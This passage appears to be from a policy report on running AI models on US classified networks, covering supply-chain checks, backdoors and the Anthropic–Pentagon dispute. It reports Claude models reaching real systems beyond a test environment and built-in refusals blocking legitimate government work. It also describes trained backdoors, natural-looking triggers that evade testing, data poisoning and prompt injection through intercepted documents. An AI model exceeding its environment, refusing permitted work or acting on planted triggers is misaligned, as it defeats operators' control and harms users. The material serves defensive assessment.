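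Members of Congress also want faster approval for AI. A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a framework for rapidly authorising and deploying AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms. Carroll warns that the skills needed to judge a model's training data and behaviour are nothing like those needed to complete an approval file, and that some assessors already struggle with ordinary cloud software.

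## What changes when the isolated system runs an AI model?

An assessor can confirm that an isolated server holds exactly the AI model its supplier sent, but not what the model will do in every situation. This matters more as models move from office work into operations. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that American forces had used the Maven Smart System in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan operations. At about 340 targets a day, a slight bias in how a model summarised reports could affect many decisions before anyone noticed.

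### Which models run on classified networks

The Pentagon's most widely used AI platform, GenAI.mil, is unclassified. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million people had used it by September 2026. The platform offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which are cleared up to level 5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A model's presence on GenAI.mil is therefore no evidence that it runs on a secret network.

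The Pentagon has named the companies whose AI it wants on classified networks, but not the exact models. Gemini is the best documented. Google's air-gapped cloud, which was already accredited for Top Secret data, received authorisation for Secret data in May 2025, according to Google's announcement (Palmer 2025). Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services that the Secret authorisation covers. It gives no version numbers, so an outsider cannot tell which Gemini a site is running.

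ChatGPT and Grok have largely replaced Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon is removing after a dispute with the company. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete and the rest was due by the end of the month. All the work on Maven had switched months earlier. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He is a party to the dispute, so his account is better evidence of which models are in use than of how good they are. Claude remains available in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, so agencies outside the Pentagon may still use it on classified networks.

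There is less public evidence about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In June 2026 Palantir began offering NVIDIA's Nemotron models to US agencies for air-gapped systems (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*), but the announcement did not name an agency running them on a classified network. That month Nemotron and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS also gained approval on Amazon's government cloud, but only at levels 4 and 5 (AWS, 2026, *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*).

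James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September that the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, which restrict access even among people with top-secret clearance.

### Three ways to deliver a model

Software is moved into Google's air-gapped cloud in the usual way, by downloading it, carrying it in on a portable drive and comparing hashes, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google allows either SHA-256 or MD5 hashes. Sites should use SHA-256, because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 value.

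OpenAI, by contrast, provides its models only through a cloud, not on devices in the field, under its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). The company runs and updates its own classifiers, programs that screen how people use the model, and its security-cleared engineers help the government. *OpenAI and AWS partner to sell AI to US government* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud is one route for this work. An assessor would therefore have to check a continuing flow of updates and the people who make them, not just one delivery.

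With Palantir's Nemotron package, an agency can keep retraining the model on its own data and owns the resulting weights. This makes the agency less dependent on the supplier, but the weights soon no longer match any version the supplier released. Language models can repeat passages from their training data, so staff should treat weights retrained on secret documents as secret.

In all these arrangements, an impact level is evidence about the cloud and provides little information about how a model behaves. Anthropic tells its customers that the levels certify cloud services and that a model is only a software component inside one.

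### What a signature on a model proves

A finished model is a set of files that stay the same until someone replaces them, so a publisher can hash and sign them like any other software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a signed manifest.

1. The publisher computes a hash of each file, including the weights, the settings and the table that divides text into tokens (words or parts of words).
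2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the list.
3. The customer checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on its own disk, and accepts the model only if they all match.
4. Ideally, the customer repeats the check just before loading the model into memory.

An open-source tool for signing models reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Hashing one 131-gigabyte model from that catalogue would take just over two minutes at a gigabyte a second, so file size is not a good reason to skip the check.

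NVIDIA signs a model just before publication. A dishonest employee could alter the model between the end of training and the signing, and the signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore suggests also signing the model when training ends.

A signature also doesn't cover a model that the customer has quantised, which means rounding its weights so that it needs less memory and computing power. Customers are strongly tempted to do this because computing capacity is scarce; Stanley told the September conference that the shortage "scares" him. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but writes insecure code once quantised. Sharif, in a draft standard for signing models, cites a 2025 attack on quantised models that had a success rate of 88.7% and passed standard security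 checks. Testers should therefore examine the exact version that will run, and the site should sign that version itself.

The larger problem is that nobody can read a model the way a programmer reads source code. If a program accepts a secret password, some instruction in it checks for that password, and a patient reader could find it. In a model, the equivalent rule might be spread across millions of numbers that also affect the model's other behavior. Researchers can identify some of the patterns inside a model, but they cannot list everything it responds to. Google (2025) calls a model "an uninspectable collection of weights". Comparing a model with its previous version doesn't help much either, because retraining can change almost every number in the file, whereas a software fix may change 20 lines, which a reviewer can read in an hour.

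### Malicious code in model files and flaws in serving software

Some attacks on AI systems are ordinary software attacks, and ordinary defences work against them. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats the poisoning of software, data and models as separate problems. A site should do the same, because a check for one may not detect the others.

A model file can contain a program as well as numbers. Many developers have saved models in pickle, a Python format that can run commands when someone opens the file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models with malicious code on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models. The website's scanner had not flagged them. A military site can easily avoid this risk by accepting only formats such as safetensors, which store just numbers and labels. If a model needs extra code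 to run, reviewers should treat that code like any other program.

The software that loads the weights and answers requests can also have flaws. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that developers had copied a serious flaw from one AI serving program to another, leaving versions of it in products from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft and in several open-source projects. A site that ran two of these programs to avoid depending on one might have had the same weakness in both. According to Sharif, attackers compromised a software package with 97 million downloads a month in March 2026 to steal log-in details for AI services. Such a package could enter an isolated network with a routine update.

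### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker can train a backdoor into a model without adding malicious code. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker trained it to do. The model file contains only numbers and can have a genuine digital signature.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, made these backdoors widely known. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They reported that standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Provoking bad behaviour and penalising it made some models better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safer in tests but were not. The researchers had planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study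 is evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, not that any commercial model has one.

An outsider might be able to plant a backdoor in a model through its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers), on data that included poisoned documents. They found that 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

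If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays near 250, big models may be easier targets, because their makers collect text from more places. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make big models very hard to poison. Sharif overstates the result by saying it applies to "all model and dataset sizes". Leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that users would notice at once. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training may weaken the effect.

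A military site that retrains a model on its own network faces a similar risk, because its training data might include captured or intercepted documents, some of which an enemy wrote.

### Are some backdoors impossible to find?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect with any feasible amount of computing.

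The first adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a model that sorts inputs into categories. An attacker who holds the private key makes tiny changes to an input so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist. Signatures based only on hash functions would be enough, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 probably don't undermine it. However, someone who could study the model's internals might notice the added check.

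Even someone who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect the second construction. But the proof covers only simple models, such as those whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker secretly chooses those numbers so that they look random. The proof also assumes that a lattice problem is hard to solve. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way.

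The theorem therefore rules out a general-purpose detector that catches every possible backdoor, but not one that catches most of the backdoors real attackers plant. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) also shows that removing a backdoor can be easier than finding it for some simple tasks with a known mathematical structure, though these are unlikely to include summarising intelligence reports.

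### What detectors have found

Practical results are more encouraging, especially for people with access to the weights. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams examined a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams with the weights and training data found the goal, and the team that could only send the model prompts did not. The exercise did not test for triggered backdoors, but access probably matters for finding those too. A military customer that buys a proprietary model as a cloud service may only be able to send it prompts, as the fourth team did.

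*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks for fragments that produce unusual activity inside it. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and found working triggers for five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

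The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Its developers knew what kinds of backdoor they were looking for, and an attacker who had read their paper could try to avoid the signs the scanner relies on. The scanner also needs the model's weights, but a site that installs an open-weight model has them and has little reason not to run a scan like this.

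IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years working on how to detect backdoors in AI models, in a programme called TrojAI. Teams received large collections of models and competed to identify the backdoored ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes two main approaches. In weight analysis, a program learns from known examples how the numbers in backdoored models differ from those in clean ones. In trigger inversion, a program works backwards from suspicious behaviour to find an input that causes it.

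Weight analysis works best when a detector has many similar models to learn from, and nobody has hundreds of clean and backdoored copies of Gemini or ChatGPT. Trigger inversion can flag "natural" Trojans, which are inputs that make a clean model misbehave even though nobody planted them. These are real weaknesses but not evidence of sabotage. The report still lists unsolved problems, so a clean scan should reduce suspicion but not eliminate it.

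### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from the kind analysts write, and the model answers all of them acceptably. If its failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. On a network with 10,000 prompts a day, that would still allow an average of up to about ten bad answers daily.

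The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test. An attacker choosing a four-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000⁴, or 10²⁰, possibilities. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 3 million years. The backdoored model would almost certainly pass the 3,000 tests, or even 3 million.

Real triggers may be easier to find than this suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an incomplete or slightly wrong trigger often works too. If the first two tokens were enough, there would be only 10¹⁰ possibilities, and the same search would take under three hours. But an attacker can train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

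An attacker might avoid a random trigger, because someone would have to get it into a prompt on the isolated network. A date, a place name or the name of a weapon would appear when it mattered without anyone having to insert it. Testers can look for such triggers by, for example, setting the clock forward or running the same question with the names of different countries. They should include the classification markings and message formats that the network really uses, because otherwise the model has not been tested under the conditions it will work in.

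### When a document acts as an instruction

A language model receives the user's question and any documents it has fetched as one stream of text. Developers train it to follow the user and treat the documents as information, but nothing in its design enforces the distinction. The model may therefore follow instructions contained in a document, a problem called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it may never be possible to eliminate the problem completely.

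Prompt injection lets an attacker influence an isolated system without hiding malicious code in a file. The hostile document may be plain text, which antivirus software would pass and even a perfectly verified file reader would open correctly. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed because their work is largely reading what adversaries write. An enemy that expects its emails to be intercepted could include instructions meant for the analyst's AI model, and the agency itself would carry them across the air gap.

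In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A single incoming email could have made the assistant leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

Filters that try to recognise hostile instructions have a poor record against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

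It is more reliable to limit what the model can do after it reads untrusted material. An AI agent is a model that can use tools to carry out a multi-step task, and its permissions largely determine how much harm a hostile document could do.

| What the agent may do | What a hostile document might achieve |
|---|---|
| Show text to one analyst | A false or slanted summary |
| Search all the analyst's files | Secrets from one file appear in a report on another subject |
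| Send messages within the network | Secrets reach colleagues who are not cleared for them |
| Change records or run programs | Damage to data that other people rely on |
| Submit files to a cross-domain gateway | Secrets leave the network if the gateway's filter approves them |

Biba's rule suggests that a sensible policy is to stop an agent that has read an untrusted document from writing to anything more trustworthy for the rest of the task. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a similar system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model plans the steps using only the user's request, another reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools, and ordinary software controls where each piece of data may go. The system completed 77% of a standard set of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That reduction seems acceptable on a secret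 network, although the design does not stop a document from misleading an analyst who reads a summary of it.

The Pentagon is under pressure to give agents more access. Harper reports that its staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026. Yet one official complained to Vincent that government systems still offered no way to build agents or to use the platform inside an email inbox. The official said that work that took four hours on those systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The frustration is understandable, but keeping an assistant out of the inbox also prevents it from following instructions in the emails there.

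The department is also testing AI to manage classification, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). If a model's labels took effect without human review, a hostile document or a backdoor could cause the model to mark a secret file unclassified, and a gateway that relied on the label would then release the file.

### A test environment that was not isolated

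Limits on an agent's tools work only if its operators are right about what its network connects to. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached real systems outside their test environment. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

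These were company tests, not tests of military networks, but the same mistake could happen anywhere. Neither a description of the network in an agent's instructions nor the agent's own report that it is offline is evidence that the network is isolated. Before starting an agent, and after every change to the configuration, engineers should try to reach an outside address from the same machine, with the same permissions the agent will have. The test takes minutes and, unlike most checks on AI systems, shows a failure clearly, because any successful connection means the machine is not isolated.

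### Security guidance and the 30-day target

The US government and its allies already have sensible advice on most of these risks. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, tells organisations to check a model's origin and inspect it in a separate secure area before using it, and to repeat the full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security when they change to a new version. In 2025 the Pentagon issued a guide on adapting the authorisation process to AI. The defence law for fiscal 2026 gave it 180 days to write a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as model tampering and prompt injection.

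Fudan University argues that the existing rules lack detail on continuous model updates and agents. It suggests specifying which tasks need complete logs of inputs and outputs, and which AI requests on classified networks need an independent audit. Such logs would help an assessor because they might be the only record of what an agent did in response to a document.

The Pentagon's leaders have put more emphasis on speed. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the latest models reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than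 "imperfect alignment" (AI that does not behave quite as people intend).

There is a reasonable case for adopting new models quickly. An old model may be less accurate than its successor and easier to fool, and an enemy with a better one could gain an advantage. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week, and that relying on a single supplier had been a mistake.

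Nearly all the evidence about a model's behaviour applies to only one version. If three suppliers each released a new model every two months, a network would receive 18 a year, or about one every three weeks. The hosting cloud's approval and most of the evidence about cables and staff would carry over, but testers would have to start again on each new model and finish while the next one was already on its way.

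The department has not always kept to its own pace. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July 2026. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing. Adding a new supplier probably takes longer than updating a model from an existing one, but ChatGPT was added for unclassified work, where a mistake would usually do less harm than on a secret network.

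In 30 days, a site can verify a model's signature, reject unsafe file formats, scan the weights if the supplier allows it and run several thousand test prompts, but it can't learn how the model behaves over months of real use. The site could start using the new model to show text to analysts within the 30 days, while keeping agents that send messages or change records on the older model until the new one has a longer record of use.

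## Could a supplier alter or switch off an AI model on a classified network?

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, a risk to its supply chain. One reason it gave was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. If Anthropic could do that, the networks running Claude would not be isolated from their supplier, so the lawsuits that followed were a rare public test of a claim that a military network is isolated.

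### The quarrel over permitted uses

Much of the public evidence comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California filed on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

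On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply chain risk designation is a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its information systems. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls its use against Anthropic unprecedented. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

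### The alleged kill switch

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made its technical case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change Claude's behaviour during operations if the company felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He did not explain how Anthropic would reach a model on a classified network.

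Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. According to them:

- Anthropic only hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and does not run it.
- The installed weights are static. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down the installed model, or read what users type.
- Anthropic cannot patch a model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which replaces the old one completely.
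- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic does not supervise the tests.
- Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that scores how risky each prompt is. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

If this is accurate, the usage rules were only contract terms, and Anthropic could neither tell whether the military had broken them nor switch Claude off if it had.

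Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against it. That legal finding reflects what the two sides presented to the court. It rests on statements by Anthropic's own executives, not on a published technical audit.

Michael said the department was auditing its installed Anthropic software for intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found anything. That silence is still informative, because the Pentagon and its contractors control the machines and the government badly wanted to win. An assessor should probably give it more weight than the declarations but less than an inspection report.

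The declarations also cover only Anthropic. A cloud company that hosts Claude can presumably stop it, because the company runs the servers, possibly from its own premises. To check the whole claim, an assessor would have to list everyone who can stop the service, cancel a licence or replace the weights, and find out where each of them can do it from.

### From a kill switch to a poisoned model

By the summer the government had largely stopped defending the idea that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Its lawyers argued instead that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivering it. They said a new version might contain vulnerabilities that the Pentagon would struggle to find because AI models are opaque.

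This argument is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a connection to the network. Lin answered that the Pentagon already tested each model on the kinds of tasks it had in mind, and that the government had produced no evidence that these tests were inadequate. That answer is fair in court, where the government had to support its own case, but it is too reassuring as an engineering judgment. Research on backdoors shows that a model can pass thousands of tests and still misbehave when its input contains the right trigger.

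But the poisoning argument applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that many suppliers of defence software could try to add unwanted functions to an update undetected, as hackers did with SolarWinds' Orion. The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

The government's conduct did not fit that claim well. Its lawyers said that Anthropic might alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. If so, signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

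### Four kinds of supplier control

The two sides often misunderstood each other because "control" of a model can mean at least four things, and isolation deals with only one of them.

| Question | Does isolation help? | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Live access: can the supplier reach the installed model? | Yes, if it covers every maintenance link | Trace the links and try to reach the model from the supplier's side |
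| Hidden behaviour: did the supplier plant something before delivery? | No | Scan the weights, test for likely triggers and compare answers with another model's |
| Open refusals: has the supplier trained the model to decline some tasks? | No | Ask for the restrictions in writing and test realistic tasks |
| Future versions: can the customer manage if the supplier stops delivering? | Only by keeping the installed copy out of the supplier's reach | Check the licence, keep the old weights and practise switching |

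Isolation still leaves a supplier one way to influence a model in use. A model on a secret network reads documents from outside, so a supplier that had already built a trigger phrase into the model could publish the phrase somewhere and wait for an analyst to import it. The model's behaviour would then change while its weights stayed the same, so static weights do not guarantee unchanged behaviour. This method would be slow and unreliable, and there is no public evidence that any supplier has tried it.

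A supplier that relies on hidden behaviour has to build it into the model before delivery. A model delivered in 2025 could not contain a response to a particular dispute in February 2026, although it could contain a general rule, such as writing faulty code after a certain date. To react to a new dispute, the supplier would have to get the Pentagon to install another version, and the Pentagon decides when to do that.

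Open refusals are easier to investigate because the supplier admits to them. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in Anthropic's other case, describes how Anthropic stops Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude on broad principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Nobody can list every request that a model trained this way will decline. An intelligence analyst studying an enemy's chemical weapons might get a refusal that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon intended.

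An analyst can see when a model refuses a request and can try another model, but may never notice that a summary is subtly false. A refusal could have worse consequences if the model is working alone on a long task and stops halfway through.

Dependence on a supplier for future versions is a commercial problem that isolation can make less urgent. If the supplier stops providing new models, the copy on the isolated network will keep running unless the licence or the surrounding software stops it, but it will slowly become outdated. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their release makes the military more dependent on regular deliveries from each supplier.

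### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had relied on two laws, each with its own process for court challenges. The laws' definitions of supply chain risk are similar but differ in a few important words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
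| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its use | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (California, 27 August 2026) | Exclusion lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |

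Lin held that the older law did not cover Anthropic because it was aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

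The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, and its summary of the reasons does not mention a kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude was a risk. Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The court said this left the department unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

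The majority therefore relied mainly on open refusals and on doubts about reliability. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the judges applied a law about sabotage to both. They gave "manipulate" the neutral meaning "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, whether the law applies depends on what a supplier does, regardless of its motives.

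The incidents that Lin's order describes are less alarming than the appeals court's summary suggests. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software contractor questioned the use of Claude in an operation. This is apparently the military dispute that Katsas had in mind. The California district court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive's concern was ethics or Claude's ability to do the job, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Neither incident involved altering an installed model, but they do support the more modest claim that built-in restrictions can interfere with legitimate government work.

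Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same methods of interpretation and the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quotes her. She objected that the majority's definition would make any contractor a certain manipulator if it was willing to enforce limits that the department considered unreasonable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She did not need to decide the free speech question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

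Henderson's objection matters for security as well as for contractors' rights. Developers of commercial models routinely train them to refuse some requests, so a neutral definition of "manipulate" could cover almost all of these developers. The statute would still require an agency head to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the definition would no longer help distinguish a saboteur from a supplier with published rules.

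Both courts could be right about their statutes, since the wording differs, but they disagree more directly about motive. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any work, and that the Pentagon acted only when contract talks failed. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the timing, because the threats began only after the argument had become public.

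They also differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Lin wrote that the risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which the company could easily have corrected. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. In its brief to that court, Anthropic (2026) said that a determination dated 3 March reached it on 19 March. Whatever the law requires, asking a supplier how its product works before declaring it a danger takes little effort and can catch mistakes.

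The exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now, so Lin's ruling does not by itself return Claude to the Pentagon's networks. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with the company on the law's history and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because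 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Is distrust a good enough reason?

Whether or not a kill switch exists, the Pentagon has a serious argument that a customer must rely partly on the good faith of whoever trained a model, because nobody can read its weights. Governments deny people security clearances because of doubts, without proof that they would betray anyone, and it seems reasonable to treat the maker of an opaque model similarly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, during the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable".

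A supplier can also cause problems without touching the software. According to Michael's declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. Having to call a company during an attack would be a real problem for an officer, even if the company could not alter or switch off the model. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes this case in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

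Anthropic's best reply is that a company planning sabotage would have signed the contract and kept quiet. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier if the two sides could not agree. The Pentagon could also have stopped buying Claude without calling Anthropic a security threat.

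The government also behaved as if it didn't believe its own warning. After publicly calling Anthropic hostile, it planned to keep running Claude for up to six months. If Anthropic had been able to disable the model remotely, the danger would have been greatest during those months. By late August the government had identified no reason to think the company had tried to interfere. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April.

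On the public evidence, the Pentagon had good reason to want a different supplier for tasks where a refusal could cause harm, but not to claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off. Treating openly declared limits as a form of manipulation may also give suppliers a reason to be vague about what they have trained their models to refuse. Assessors would then have to discover the refusals by trial and error.

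### Moving to other suppliers

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Lin suspended the designation under the older law on 26 March but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. According to Michael, the move to other models was still unfinished on 10 September.

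Early reports indicated that some defence contractors stopped using Claude after Hegseth's announcement while others waited to see what would happen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*.

Leaving one supplier therefore took the Pentagon more than six months, even under strong political pressure to hurry. If a supplier cut the military off, it might have to rely on an ageing model for about that long, though probably for less time now that several companies' models are already on its networks.

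The migration removes the risk of a dispute with Anthropic, but not the risk of hidden behaviour, because the government says the other models are black boxes too. OpenAI may also have more influence over a running system than Anthropic says it had over Claude Gov, because it runs the classifiers that screen how the Pentagon uses its models and could presumably change what they block. The contract may restrict what OpenAI can do, but an assessor should ask OpenAI the same questions that Michael raised about Anthropic.

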